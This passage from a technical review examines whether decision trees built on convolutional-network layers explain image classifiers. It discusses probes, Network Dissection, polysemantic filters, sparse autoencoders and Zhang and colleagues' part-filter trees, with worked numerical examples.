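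Wan and colleagues trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours some scales over others. In the example, doubling the weights of feature 1 raises the sum of their squares from 8.25 to 33, while halving the filter's weights reduces the penalty on the filter. Weight decay therefore narrows the choice of scale, but it favours small weights whether or not the resulting groups make sense. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) recommends analysing representations through quantities that such changes do not affect. Class scores are one example, so a hierarchy clustered from the scores on a set of images would avoid the problem.

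There is also evidence that real networks vary less in this way than the algebra allows. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) find that networks can compute the same function with different internal representations, but that these representations can vary much less among networks that are robust to noise in their parameters. They prove this for two-layer linear networks and use simulations for nonlinear ones.

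Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, compared the class vectors of ten ImageNet classifiers by cosine similarity, as one would to build a hierarchy. Broad groups such as birds or weapons recurred across architectures, but the order of close neighbours varied. A split between animals and vehicles is therefore probably not just an accident of scaling, though a particular merge near the leaves is less reliable.

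### Predictions that depend on the background

In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Li (2026) cut animals and vehicles out of photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds to separate the influence of an object from that of its surroundings. The study used eight kinds of object, with 100 cut-outs of each, and eight kinds of background. Each cut-out appeared once on every kind of background, at the same size and in the centre. Forty ImageNet classifiers, including convolutional networks, then had to pick the right object out of the eight.

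Li used half of the classifiers to find the hardest way to pair each object with a different background, then tested that pairing on the other half with new photographs. The hardest pairing put airplanes on buildings, trucks on the sea and cats on grass, for example. Pasting alone can confuse a classifier, so Li also pasted every object back onto its original background and excluded classifiers whose number of correct answers changed by more than 8 in 800. The remaining 14 classifiers averaged 50.3% accuracy with random pairings and 43.7% with the hardest one.

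The effect varies widely between objects around that average. In the half of the classifiers used to choose the pairing, accuracy on airplanes was 51.3 points lower against buildings than for the same cut-outs on plain grey, but only 4.2 points lower against clouds. Visual clutter, which could make any object harder to pick out against a building, is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because airplanes also lost 30.2 points on snow and 36.5 on the sea. Since accuracy was no higher on clouds than on grey, the other backgrounds seem to hurt airplane recognition more than clouds help it.

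Dogs never lost more than 2.1 points, perhaps because the probability for "dog" is the sum of the probabilities for over a hundred ImageNet breeds. Airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea contributed the most to the overall drop. Without those two objects and two backgrounds, the drop shrinks to about 3 points.

Bersch and colleagues also ran the opposite test. They erased the object from 1,137 ImageNet photos, filled the gap with inpainting software and kept only the results that passed a visual check. Six networks, two of them convolutional, still predicted the missing object's class in 13.3% of cases on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. About a quarter of the wrong predictions were among the 25 classes nearest to the true one. Across all 35 networks, such near misses were 8.9 times as common as in a shuffled baseline.

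"Nearest" here means having the most similar final-layer weights, with similarity averaged over ten networks. An induced hierarchy also groups classes by the similarity of their final-layer weights, so it would probably send many of these empty scenes to the right part of the tree. The user might see the path "animal, bird" for a picture with no bird in it.

Neither study included a neural-backed tree, but for an airplane on clouds, one would probably have given a path such as "vehicle, aircraft, airplane", with high probabilities and no mention of clouds. If the tree put the same airplane in another class when it was in front of a building, the user could find the node where the path went wrong, but the path would not mention the building either. The user would have to change the background to discover that the building caused the error, and that test works just as well with an ordinary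 final layer. The tree helps locate the effect, because comparing the node probabilities for the two pictures shows which decisions depend on the background.

Different failures can also look alike at the final layer. Bersch and colleagues examined a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches, and estimated which class each patch indicated. In some of the network's errors few patches indicated the correct class, but in others many did. The correct class was among the network's top five predictions in 98.7% of the errors where many patches indicated it, compared with 37% of the errors where few did. A final-layer tree could show that the network came close to the correct class, but it couldn't show that many patches had indicated that class, because its input is the combined vector. Bersch and colleagues point out that whether convolutional networks fail in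 the same way is an open question.

### Catching mistakes without knowing the cause

Wan and colleagues could reply that they never set out to explain the backbone. Their standard was whether people can spot the model's mistakes, which doesn't require knowing whether fur or grass produced "animal". Someone who sees "vehicle" on the path for a photo of a dog knows the model has gone wrong.

This reply is strongest where people can judge the group but not the class. Most people can't name a rare bird, but they can see that it isn't a reptile, so a path that begins with "reptile" exposes an error they might miss from the species name alone. For an everyday object such as a dog, the predicted class is enough to reveal the mistake. The tree helped people find errors in a survey, but they weren't shown the predicted class, so the results don't establish how much the path would add in normal use.

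A definition based on mistakes also leaves out predictions that are right for a bad reason. Suppose a classifier correctly labels an airplane because of the clouds behind it. Every step on the path may be correct too, and the classifier fails only when an airplane stands in front of a hangar. Anyone deciding whether to rely on the classifier needs to anticipate such failures, but can't do so from the path for the first picture.

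Wan and colleagues also claim more for their trees than the narrow definition covers. They motivate the work with fields such as medicine and finance, where people need to be able to justify predictions. They criticise saliency maps for offering no insight when a model attends to the right object for the wrong reasons. The tree helps a little in that case by showing whether the model confused an animal with a vehicle or one dog breed with another. But if the wrong reason is the background, a saliency map may be more useful because it at least marks a place in the image.

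## What the intermediate convolutional layers represent

A tree attached to an earlier layer could show whether a prediction of "dog" depended on fur or on grass, but only if the activations at that layer distinguish the two in a way that a node can test. An oblique node needs only a weighted sum of activations that separates them, while an axis-aligned node needs individual filters with recognisable meanings.

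### What a weighted sum can extract

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained a separate linear classifier, or probe, on each layer to measure what weighted sums can extract from it. A probe at layer k takes the activations hₖ and computes softmax(W·hₖ + b), which gives one probability per class. Training adjusts only W and b, not the network, so a probe is much like a second final layer attached partway through. The training problem is convex, so it has no poor local minima, and a high error mostly reflects the features rather than a failure in training.

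Some layers produce hundreds of thousands of activations per image, too many for a practical probe. For ResNet-50, whose convolutional layers form 16 blocks, Alain and Bengio replaced each feature map with its average. These are some of their results on ImageNet:

| Position of the probe | Numbers per image | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Input image | 3 | 99% |
| After block 3 | 256 | 88% |
| After block 7 | 512 | 76% |
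| After block 8 | 1,024 | 77% |
| After block 13 | 1,024 | 51% |
| After block 14 | 2,048 | 41% |
| After block 16 | 2,048 | 31% |

Later probes have an advantage because they receive more numbers. The probe on the input gets only three, the photo's average red, green and blue. But the error still falls by 26 points from block 8 to block 13, where every probe receives 1,024 numbers, so the features themselves must become easier for a linear classifier to separate. They don't gain information about the image, since no layer can add any that the previous layer lacked.

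A low probe error doesn't prove that the network learned anything at that layer. In a small, untrained network for MNIST digits, Alain and Bengio found that the probe error was 8% at the input and 2% in later layers. Random filters already make digits easier to separate, so the fair comparison for a trained layer is the same layer with random weights.

A probe's success also doesn't prove that the network uses the information. In the toy network, z₁ + z₃ − z₂ − z₄ is 12 for a vertical bar in column 2 or 3 and −12 for one in column 4 or 5, so a probe could tell perfectly which half of the image contains the bar. But the next layer adds z₁ through z₄ with equal weights, so h₁ is 12 either way and the class scores are identical. If crosses were more common on the left in the training images, a tree fitted to the true labels might split on position, which the network does not use.

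Ablation can test whether a network uses a filter, but overall accuracy is too coarse a measure. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), removing one filter from a classifier of 365 kinds of place lowered its accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, though the loss was uneven across classes. Checking a tree node by ablation would therefore require measuring accuracy on the classes that the node separates.

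### Broad groups and single classes

If a network separates broad groups before single classes, a tree that cuts the network at an early layer might at least get its first decisions right. Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) looked for this order in ImageNet classifiers in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*. They counted how often each class was mistaken for every other class and sorted the classes by similarity. More than 98% of the mistakes confused one natural object with another or one man-made object with another. With two groups of roughly equal size, random mistakes would stay within a group only about half the time.

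A linear classifier was trained on each layer's features, as in Alain and Bengio's work. The classifiers on early layers assigned images to the right broad group almost as often as the output layer did, but telling narrower groups apart required deeper layers.

Alsallakh and colleagues also ranked the filters of the 2014 network GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) by how specifically they respond to wheeled vehicles. Their score divides the lower quartile of a filter's responses to vehicles by the upper quartile of its responses to everything else. No filter in the first inception module (a group of parallel convolutions) responded specifically to wheeled vehicles, but some in the sixth did. Several of the vehicle filters also responded strongly to mammals, apparently because the mammals and vehicles had similar poses. No filter showed a clear difference for the group "devices", so even a sensible group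 of classes may have no filter specific to it.

Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues located the groups without training a classifier (*Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, 2020). They ran 90,000 ImageNet photos from 300 classes through ResNet152 and treated each photo's activations at a layer as a point in space. They looked for density peaks, regions where many points lie close together.

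| Layer | Density peaks |
|---|---|
| Input | Two, roughly light and dark images |
| 34 | One |
| 97 | Two, mostly animals and mostly man-made objects |
| 142 | The same two, with 97% of the images |
| 145 to 148 | Groups such as dogs, insects, birds and ships, and some single classes |
| 152 | About one per class |

The adjusted Rand index measures how well the peaks match a given grouping, with 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one. For animals and man-made objects, it reached only 0.22 between layers 97 and 142. With two equal peaks and two equal groups, that would put only about 73% of the images in the right peak. For single classes, the index was 0 up to layer 142 and then rose to 0.55 over the last few layers. Over those same layers, the share of a photo's 30 nearest neighbours that belonged to its own class rose from 0.10 to 0.72.

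This looks much more abrupt than the steady improvement of the probes in ResNet-50, and it places the broad groups in later layers than Alsallakh and colleagues do. The networks differ, but the measures probably account for most of the disagreement. Distances between points depend on every activation, so two photos of dogs are close only if their shared features outweigh differences in lighting, position and background. A linear classifier can find one useful direction and ignore the rest. Doimo and colleagues also report that a broader measure of similarity to the output (linear centred kernel alignment) rises steadily from the early layers. An oblique node is also a linear test, so the probes are a better guide to what a tree could extract. The density peaks are more relevant to building a hierarchy by clustering an intermediate layer's activations.

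The sudden change may also be specific to datasets with many classes. Doimo and colleagues found a smoother transition on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

### Matching filters to concepts

Probes show that a layer can distinguish classes, but not which features are involved. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) tries to name each filter using Broden, a collection of images labelled with about 1,200 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, object parts, objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels that a concept covers.

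For each filter, the method finds the threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, counting all positions in all images. It enlarges each feature map to the size of the labelled image and marks the pixels above the threshold. It then compares this mask M with the labelled region L by intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|, summed over the images.

Suppose two images contain wheels. In one, the mask covers 40 pixels and the wheel covers 50, with an intersection of 30 and a union of 60. In the other, the mask covers 20 pixels of grass and misses a 30-pixel wheel, so the intersection is 0 and the union is 50. The filter's IoU for "wheel" is (30 + 0)/(60 + 50) = 0.27. Bau and colleagues give each filter the label with its highest IoU and call the filter a detector if that IoU exceeds 0.04.

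That cutoff is low. If the mask and the concept each cover 100 pixels, an overlap of 8 pixels is enough (8/192 = 0.042), so 92% of the pixels that a "wheel detector" highlights may not belong to wheels. But a much higher cutoff would exclude large concepts. Since the mask covers only about 0.5% of all pixels, a concept that covers 5% of them can't score above 0.1, even if every highlighted pixel falls within the concept.

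Human descriptions provide a check on the automatic labels. Raters described the filters of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, based on the image patches that activated them most, and other raters confirmed or rejected the descriptions. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended version of the study, sorts the confirmed descriptions by type. The last column gives the share of filters with confirmed descriptions whose automatic label raters also accepted.

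| Layer | Filters | Described | Colour | Texture | Material | Part | Object | Scene | Automatic label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 57 | 36 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 37% |
| conv2 | 256 | 126 | 45 | 53 | 2 | 0 | 22 | 4 | 56% |
| conv3 | 384 | 247 | 44 | 64 | 2 | 13 | 109 | 15 | 54% |
| conv4 | 384 | 258 | 19 | 72 | 9 | 17 | 127 | 14 | 59% |
| conv5 | 256 | 194 | 12 | 23 | 8 | 16 | 114 | 21 | 71% |

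Colours fall from 63% of the described filters in conv1 to 6% in conv5, while objects rise from 4% to 59%. Parts never exceed about 8%, which leaves few filters for a tree that is meant to give reasons such as "has wheels". Filters in a VGG-16 scene classifier matched more parts. According to *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), they matched 25 different parts and 28 object classes at conv5_1, and 22 and 51 at conv5_3, the last convolutional layer.

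Bau and colleagues also tested whether individual filters are easier to name than arbitrary directions in the space of activations. They applied a random rotation to the 256 activations at each position of conv5, so that every new activation was a mixture of the old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The rotation loses no information, and in the extended study, networks with retrained upper layers reached 51.9% accuracy without it and 51.7% with it.

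An oblique tree could keep the same accuracy after such a rotation by changing its weights. But it would be harder to read, because a node that had needed only two or three filters would usually need most of the 256 mixtures, and few of these would represent anything we could name.

### Filters with mixed meanings

Even unrotated filters are often poor inputs for an axis-aligned tree. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) shows that feature map 1660 in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 responds strongly to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. A node that tests whether this map is active would send both to the same branch, and any name for the node would be wrong for one of them.

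A concept can also be spread over many filters. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, compared the best single AlexNet filter for each Broden concept with a learned weighted sum of all the filters in a layer. For 88.1% of concepts, the weighted sum at conv5 did at least as well as the best filter at deciding whether an image contains the concept. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a weighted sum can always copy the best filter by giving the others zero weight, so it should lose only when training goes wrong. It is more informative that accuracy levelled off only at about 50 of the 256 filters for most types of concept, although scenes needed about 15. An oblique node with 50 weights can test for such a concept but isn't easy to read.

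Fong and Vedaldi also found that about 15% of the conv1 filters were the best match for at least 20 concepts when the task was to outline the concept, and for at least 30 when it was to detect it. Some sharing was inevitable, since there were over ten concepts per filter. Sharing also doesn't necessarily mean that a filter is incoherent. One conv5 filter responded to sheep, horses and cows, and the common theme seems to be the torso of a farm animal.

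Even the best filter for a concept often missed it, which is a more serious problem for a tree because a tree has to route every image, including those with weak activations. On many images of dogs or trains, the best filter's mask didn't overlap the labelled region at all. Judging a filter by the images that activate it most strongly can therefore make it look more reliable than it is.

### Separating the mixtures

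Several groups have tried to obtain cleaner features from existing networks. (Another approach trains the filters with an extra loss that pushes each one towards a single object part.) The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) gives the usual form. An encoder computes z = ReLU(Wₑ(h − b)) from the activations h, and a decoder turns z into an approximation ĥ of h. Training minimises

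‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises large or numerous nonzero entries in z. Because z has many more entries than h, clocks and cauliflowers could each have their own entry. Another version keeps only the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero.

Sparse autoencoders have worked on convolutional layers. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied them to the early layers of InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet). The autoencoders split some mixed filters into clearer features and revealed detectors for curves at orientations that no single filter had seemed to cover. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, extended the approach to later layers of the same network. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used an autoencoder with 16,384 features, of which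 16 could be active at once, and took its input from a ResNet-18. The features became more consistent when the loss put more weight on inputs that already had a single meaning. But that ResNet-18 was trained with a method that encourages such inputs, so the improvement may not carry over to an ordinary ResNet-18.

Much of the recent work uses other kinds of vision network. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) finds sparse features better suited to interpretation than raw ones. It scores how far a feature has a single meaning by measuring the similarity between the images that activate it most, and *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) adopts the same score. The score has the weakness that Fong and Vedaldi identified. A feature could score well on its strongest images and still respond to unrelated things at the lower threshold where a tree node splits.

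A tree built on an autoencoder would also inherit the autoencoder's reconstruction errors. If the reconstruction ĥ differs from the original activations h, the tree explains a slightly different network and loses fidelity even before it makes any decisions. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) add in *DUNE* that ordinary sparse autoencoders produce different features on repeated runs, so two trees could explain the same network in different terms.

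Their own method avoids the reconstruction error by splitting a filter's incoming weights. For the positions that activate a filter most, it calculates how much each activation in the previous layer contributed, then clusters these contributions. Each cluster gets its own subunit, and the subunits' weights always add up to the filter's original weights.

Suppose a filter computes 2q₁ + 2q₂ + q₃, where q₁ is active for dogs, q₂ for violins and q₃ for both. The two subunits are 2q₁ + 0.5q₃ and 2q₂ + 0.5q₃. A dog with q = (3, 0, 1) and a violin with q = (0, 3, 1) both produce a value of 7 in the original filter. The subunits give 6.5 and 0.5 for the dog, and 0.5 and 6.5 for the violin. A tree could separate the dog from the violin with one axis-aligned test on either subunit, while the network's output stays the same.

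Bağcı and colleagues report that their subunits match or exceed the best existing methods at having single meanings. The method of Hesse and colleagues is also exact, but it needs class labels and handles two concepts at a time. Across the mixed feature maps that Hesse and colleagues found, the new map for one concept averaged 114% of the original activation on images of that concept and −9% on images of the other. The new map for the other concept averaged 125% on images of its own concept and −21% on images of the first.

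### Choosing the cut layer

Cutting the network at an earlier layer can reveal why it made a mistake. At the sixth inception module of GoogLeNet, the four filters most relevant to strawberries respond to red objects, dotted objects, objects with bumps and triangular natural objects. Alsallakh and colleagues found that unripe strawberries and greyscale photos of strawberries don't activate the filter for red objects, and that the network often misclassifies them. A tree built at that layer could show that the red colour was missing.

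Cutting ResNet-50 after block 13 would let the tree account for three more blocks, but the error of a linear probe rises from 31% to 51%. A tree with many oblique nodes isn't limited to a single linear boundary, so it might recover some of the lost accuracy, though it would be larger and harder to read. It would also have many more inputs. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 produces 512 maps of 14×14 cells, or 100,352 activations. Averaging each map reduces these to 512 values but discards the positions of the activations, which are part of the reason to look inside the network.

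A single layer may not suit every decision in the tree. Alsallakh and colleagues found that intermediate features of GoogLeNet classify simple objects such as ping-pong balls more accurately than its output layer, and they suggest making decisions at several depths. When they added branch classifiers for broad groups to AlexNet's convolutional layers during training, AlexNet's error fell from 42.6% to 34.3%. A tree could similarly use features from a middle layer for its root decision and features from near the end of the network to separate dog breeds.

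If the network is cut at only one point, the later convolutional layers look like the best compromise, because many of their filters match objects and some match parts. A tree on conv1 would leave almost none of the network hidden, but its paths would consist mostly of tests for colours and textures, and a user would have to work out how these combine to identify a dog.

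## Trees built from object-part filters

A tree can use "has a wing" as a reason only if some filter responds to wings, and few filters in an ordinary network match a single object part. In *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018) therefore first retrain the end of the network so that each filter in the last convolutional layer tends to respond to one part, such as a head or a leg. They then build a tree that shows how much each part adds to the class score. The cut layer is the last convolutional layer, so the tree covers only the fully connected layers after it.

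### Training a filter to find one part

The filters come from earlier work by the same group. In *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017) train filters without part labels by adding a loss to each filter that is low when the filter is active in a single place or not at all.

On an n×n feature map, the part may be at any of n² positions or missing from the image, which makes n² + 1 cases. Each case has a template, a grid of the same size that describes the ideal map. If the part is at position μ, the template's value at position p is

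T(p) = τ · max(1 − β·|p − μ|/n, −1),

where |p − μ| counts the horizontal and vertical steps between the two positions, τ is a small positive constant and β is 4. In the template for a missing part, every value is −τ.

On a 3×3 map with the part in the centre, the template's values are τ in the centre, −τ/3 in the four cells beside it and −τ in the corners. On the 14×14 maps of VGG-16, the values are positive only within three steps of the part, an area of at most 25 of the 196 cells.

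The match between a map x and a template T is the sum of their products, cell by cell. A 3×3 map with a single activation of 6 in the top left corner has a match of 6τ with the template for that corner. A second activation of 6 in the bottom right corner lowers the match to 0. These matches become probabilities through p(x|T) = exp(Σ x·T)/Z, where Z adds up the same exponential over the maps of all training images. The filter loss is the negative mutual information between maps and templates:

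Loss = −Σ p(T) Σ p(x|T) · log(p(x|T)/p(x)),

with the outer sum over templates and the inner sum over maps. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another, so the loss is low if each map leaves little doubt about which template applies. The 2017 paper shows that the loss equals a constant plus two kinds of uncertainty, one about whether the part is present and one about where it is.

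During training, each filter belongs to the class whose images activate it most. The loss moves the filter's activation map towards the template centred on its strongest activation if the image is from that class, and towards the template for a missing part if the image is from another class.

The network also masks each map, during both training and inference. It multiplies the map by the template centred on the strongest activation and sets negative results to 0. In VGG-16, this removes any activation more than three steps from the peak.

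The method assumes that an image contains one object and that each part appears in it once. It treats a shape that repeats across the image as a texture, so it can't produce a filter for a zebra's stripes or for grass.

### How much the loss and the mask contribute

The group retrains the last convolutional layer and inserts a second layer of part filters after it. In *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested the mask without the loss on six kinds of animal from VOC Part, a set of photos with labelled parts. They measured how much the distance between a filter's strongest activation and landmarks such as the head varies from image to image. This variation should be low for a filter that always detects the same part.

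For VGG-16, the value was 0.125 with an ordinary extra layer, 0.094 with the mask alone, and 0.096 with both the mask and the loss. The mask therefore accounts for the whole improvement here, although the loss reportedly helps in the first of the two retrained layers.

The loss has a clearer effect on how concentrated the activations are. With the loss, 57% of the total activation before masking lay within the mask's positive area, compared with 37% without it. Even with the loss, the mask removes 43% of the activation, which an explanation based on the masked maps leaves out.

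The part filters also lowered accuracy when a network had to separate one kind of animal from other images. An ordinary VGG-16 was right 98.66% of the time at this task on VOC Part. Adding the mask reduced accuracy to 97.02%, and adding the loss as well reduced it to 95.39%, more than tripling the ordinary network's error rate. But when one network had to tell all six animals apart, the part filters raised accuracy from 89.71% to 91.60%. The retrained networks were usually easier to fool with adversarial attacks, which are tiny pixel changes designed to alter a prediction.

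However, single filters became better tests after retraining. A threshold on one filter's strongest activation told birds from random images with 72.1% accuracy on average in an ordinary VGG-16 and 82.4% in the retrained one. This would help an axis-aligned tree, but the group built a different kind.

### From a class score to contributions

For any one image, each ReLU in the fully connected layers either passes its input on or outputs 0. With those choices fixed, the layers reduce to a weighted sum. The class score is therefore

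y = Σ g·x + b,

where x runs over every activation in the last convolutional layer, g is the gradient of y with respect to that activation, and b is whatever remains. The product g·x is the activation's contribution. This equation is exact, but only for that image, because another image switches different ReLUs on and off and so has different gradients.

VGG-16 has 100,352 activations in this layer. Zhang and colleagues reduce them to one number per filter by summing each feature map, and they average each map's gradients over all positions. This gives y ≈ g·x + b, where g and x each have one entry per filter. They also rescale by each filter's usual activation, which cancels out in the product g·x.

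The justification given for averaging the gradient over each map is that the map has a single peak. In that case, the exact contribution is the peak's activation times the gradient at the peak. The average gradient is a good substitute only if the later layers respond to the part in the same way wherever it appears. This is not guaranteed, because a fully connected layer has separate weights for every position. If the gradient were 2 at the peak and 0 at the other 195 positions, the average would be only about 0.01.

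### Merging images into a tree

Each category has its own tree, which starts as a root with one leaf for every training image of that category. Each leaf holds its image's gradient vector, scaled to length 1, with the score and b divided by the same factor. The algorithm then repeatedly merges two of the root's children into a new node, which becomes their parent.

A merged node summarises its images with one linear formula, w·x + b. To find w, the algorithm first computes ḡ, the unit vector with the highest total cosine similarity to the images' gradients. It then chooses b and which filters in ḡ to keep, setting the rest to 0, to minimise the squared error in the scores plus a small penalty for each filter kept. Zhang and colleagues call the result a decision mode, meaning a common way the network uses parts to recognise the category.

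The choice of which nodes to merge depends on the objective

E = [Π P(xᵢ) / Π Q(xᵢ)] · exp(−β|V|).

Here β is a new constant set to 1, and |V| is the number of nodes directly below the root. The products run over the images of the category. P(xᵢ) is a softmax of the tree's scores over all training images, including those outside the category, so it is high if image i scores well above the rest. Q(xᵢ) is the same quantity for the initial tree. The first factor measures how well the tree still separates the category from everything else, and the second favours fewer nodes.

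Each merge removes one node from below the root, which adds 1 to log E, so a merge is worthwhile if it lowers total log P by less than 1. At each step the algorithm merges the pair with the largest gain in log E per image, and it stops when no merge would increase log E.

### An example with three filters

Suppose a bird classifier has a beak filter, an eye filter and a wing filter, and someone has labelled the first two "head". Images A and B are in the training set and image C is new. All three have b = 0, and each list gives the beak, eye and wing values in that order.

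| Image | Activations | Gradient | Contributions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, perched bird | 4, 2, 0 | 0.8, 0.6, 0 | 3.2, 1.2, 0 | 4.4 |
| B, flying bird | 2, 0, 2 | 0.8, 0, 0.6 | 1.6, 0, 1.2 | 2.8 |
| C, flying bird | 2, 1, 3 | 0.6, 0, 0.8 | 1.2, 0, 2.4 | 3.6 |

To merge A and B, the algorithm adds their gradients and scales the sum to length 1, which gives ḡ = (0.88, 0.33, 0.33). The beak filter alone then fits the two scores as well as all three filters do, so the penalty removes the other two. The merged node has w = (0.88, 0, 0) and b = 0.95, and its scores are 4.48 for A and 2.72 for B, both within 0.09 of the network's. If A and B are the only training images, total log P falls by about 0.01. Log E therefore rises by 0.99, so the algorithm merges A and B.

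To explain image C, one runs the network, computes the gradient and starts at the root. At each node, C moves to the child whose w has the highest cosine similarity to C's gradient. The root's only child here is the merged node. Below it, the similarity is 0.48 for A and 0.96 for B, so C ends at B.

Each node on the path offers an explanation. The contributions are the node's weights times C's own activations, added up over the filters that share a part name:

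| Source | Head | Wing |
|---|---|---|
| Merged node | 1.77 | 0 |
| Leaf B | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| C's own gradient | 1.2 | 2.4 |

The wing contributes two thirds of C's score but is missing from the merged node's explanation. The node still closely fits the scores of A and B because the strength of the beak activation happens to predict them.

### Accuracy and fit at different depths

Zhang and colleagues tested AlexNet and three VGG networks. They trained a separate binary classifier for each category, such as "horse or not", using the six animals in VOC Part, thirty animals from an ImageNet detection dataset, and a set of bird photos treated as one category. These are the results for VGG-16 on VOC Part, where the retrained network itself scored 95.4%:

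| Tree level | Nodes | Tree accuracy | Error in the score | Match of contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 3.8 | 94.2% | 0.052 | 0.22 |
| 5th | 25.7 | 91.0% | 0.066 | 0.30 |
| 10th | 59.0 | 90.1% | 0.070 | 0.36 |
| 50th | 219.5 | 89.8% | 0.051 | 0.53 |
| 100th | 361.5 | 89.4% | 0.035 | 0.67 |
| Leaves | one per image | 88.2% | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The error is a fraction of the largest score. The last column compares each filter's contribution according to the node with its contribution according to the image's own gradient by dividing the smaller by the larger. A value of 1 is a perfect match, and a contribution with the wrong sign counts as 0.

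The second level has about four nodes, so a person could read all of it, but its contributions match the network's least closely. The match is three times as good at the hundredth level, but that level has 361 nodes, more than anyone would study to understand how a network recognises horses. The other networks show the same pattern, and across all of them the match ranges from 0.21 to 0.47 at the second level and from 0.37 to 0.82 at the hundredth.

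The low values may exaggerate the problem somewhat, because a filter that the node leaves out scores 0 even if it contributed almost nothing, and the published formula doesn't weight filters by importance. But the measure also doesn't capture any error from averaging the gradients, because it uses the simplified g·x as the ground truth.

The authors seem to have computed the match and error columns on the images they built the tree from, because the leaves have a match of 1.00 and an error of 0.00. These values are expected only if each image reaches its own leaf. A new image would reach the leaf of some other image, whose gradient would differ at least slightly from its own, so the match on new images could be lower.

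Accuracy falls with depth, which is unusual for a decision tree. Zhang and colleagues explain that the tree is built to represent patterns common to one category and does not take other images into account. A photo of a car is still assigned to the most similar horse node, and with hundreds of nodes available, one of them is probably more likely to give it a high score.

They don't report fidelity. With accuracies of 94.2% and 95.4% on a yes-or-no question, it must lie between 89.6% and 98.8%.

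The tree's estimates are more accurate when the contributions are added up by part. In this test, Zhang and colleagues removed the activations of all filters for one part, such as the breast, and recorded how much the network's score changed. Because this test ablates the network, it is stricter than comparing the tree with gradients. On the bird photos, the estimates were off by 1.3% of the average score at the tree's second level and by 0.9% at its hundredth.

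Errors in individual filters can cancel within a part, which would help explain why these results look so much better. In the example, the merged node omits the eye filter for image A, but its total for the head is 3.5, compared with a true value of 4.4. Errors may also cancel between images, making the results look better than they are, because the published formula averages the differences without taking their absolute values. It is hard to judge whether an error of 1.3% is small without knowing how much each part contributes.

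### Whether this is a decision tree

*Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees* builds a clustering tree that Hada and colleagues say "is not a decision tree in the usual sense". They are right, because no node tests a feature of the image and the leaves are training images instead of classes. Zhang and Zhu had already written in their survey that the tree "is not designed for classification". However, Hada and colleagues wrongly describe the method as clustering neurons or input features to explain a single image, when it clusters images and covers a whole category.

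More importantly, unlike an ordinary tree, this one can't run without the network. An image's path depends on the gradient of its score, which takes a forward pass and a backward pass to compute. Because the network is needed to select the formula for each image, the tree's 94.2% accuracy doesn't mean that four linear formulas could replace the fully connected layers.

Tracing an image's path through the tree requires its gradient g, which also weakens the case for using the tree on a single image, since multiplying g by x gives the contributions that the tree only approximates. The tree is more useful as a summary of many images. For example, it can show that the network recognises one group of birds mainly by their heads and another mainly by their wings, which wouldn't be obvious from a list of separate gradients.

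Even then, the explanation begins with part names. For the ImageNet animals, people looked at each filter's responses and chose a name. For the other two datasets, the method assigned each filter the nearest annotated part. The annotated parts in the bird photos were the breast, forehead, nape and tail, so a filter that responded to wings would have been given one of those four names. The 2019 paper, which used hand-labelled filters, found that 11.5% of the filters in a bird classifier responded to wings. It also notes that a part filter often covers a region with no name, such as the join between the torso and the tail.

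The convolutional layers before the filters remain unexplained, so the user still doesn't know whether a head filter responded to the ears, the fur or the outline. The tree also leaves out the background unless some filter covers it. The experiments couldn't show much about the background, because the group cropped its positive images to the animal when training the part filters.

### Filters for regions and residual networks

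The filter loss was limited to older architectures. Zhang and colleagues left residual networks out of their 2017 tests because skip connections can mix the patterns of several filters in a single feature map. The tree paper states that the loss is incompatible with residual networks.

Members of the research group later removed this restriction with a different loss. *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) divides a layer's filters into groups and trains the filters in each group to be active in the same places. The similarity of two filters is the correlation between their feature maps plus 1, so it ranges from 0 to 2. For each group, the method divides the total similarity between the group's filters by the total similarity between those filters and all filters in the layer. The loss is minus the sum of these ratios.

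Suppose four filters form two pairs, with a correlation of 0.8 within each pair and 0 between the pairs. Each filter has a similarity of 2 with itself, so the similarities within a pair add up to 2 + 2 + 1.8 + 1.8 = 7.6. The similarities to the other pair add 4, so the ratio is 7.6/11.6 = 0.66. If the correlation between the pairs falls to −0.5, the ratio rises to 7.6/9.6 = 0.79. Training therefore favours groups that respond to different places. The algorithm alternates between adjusting the network's weights and regrouping the filters.

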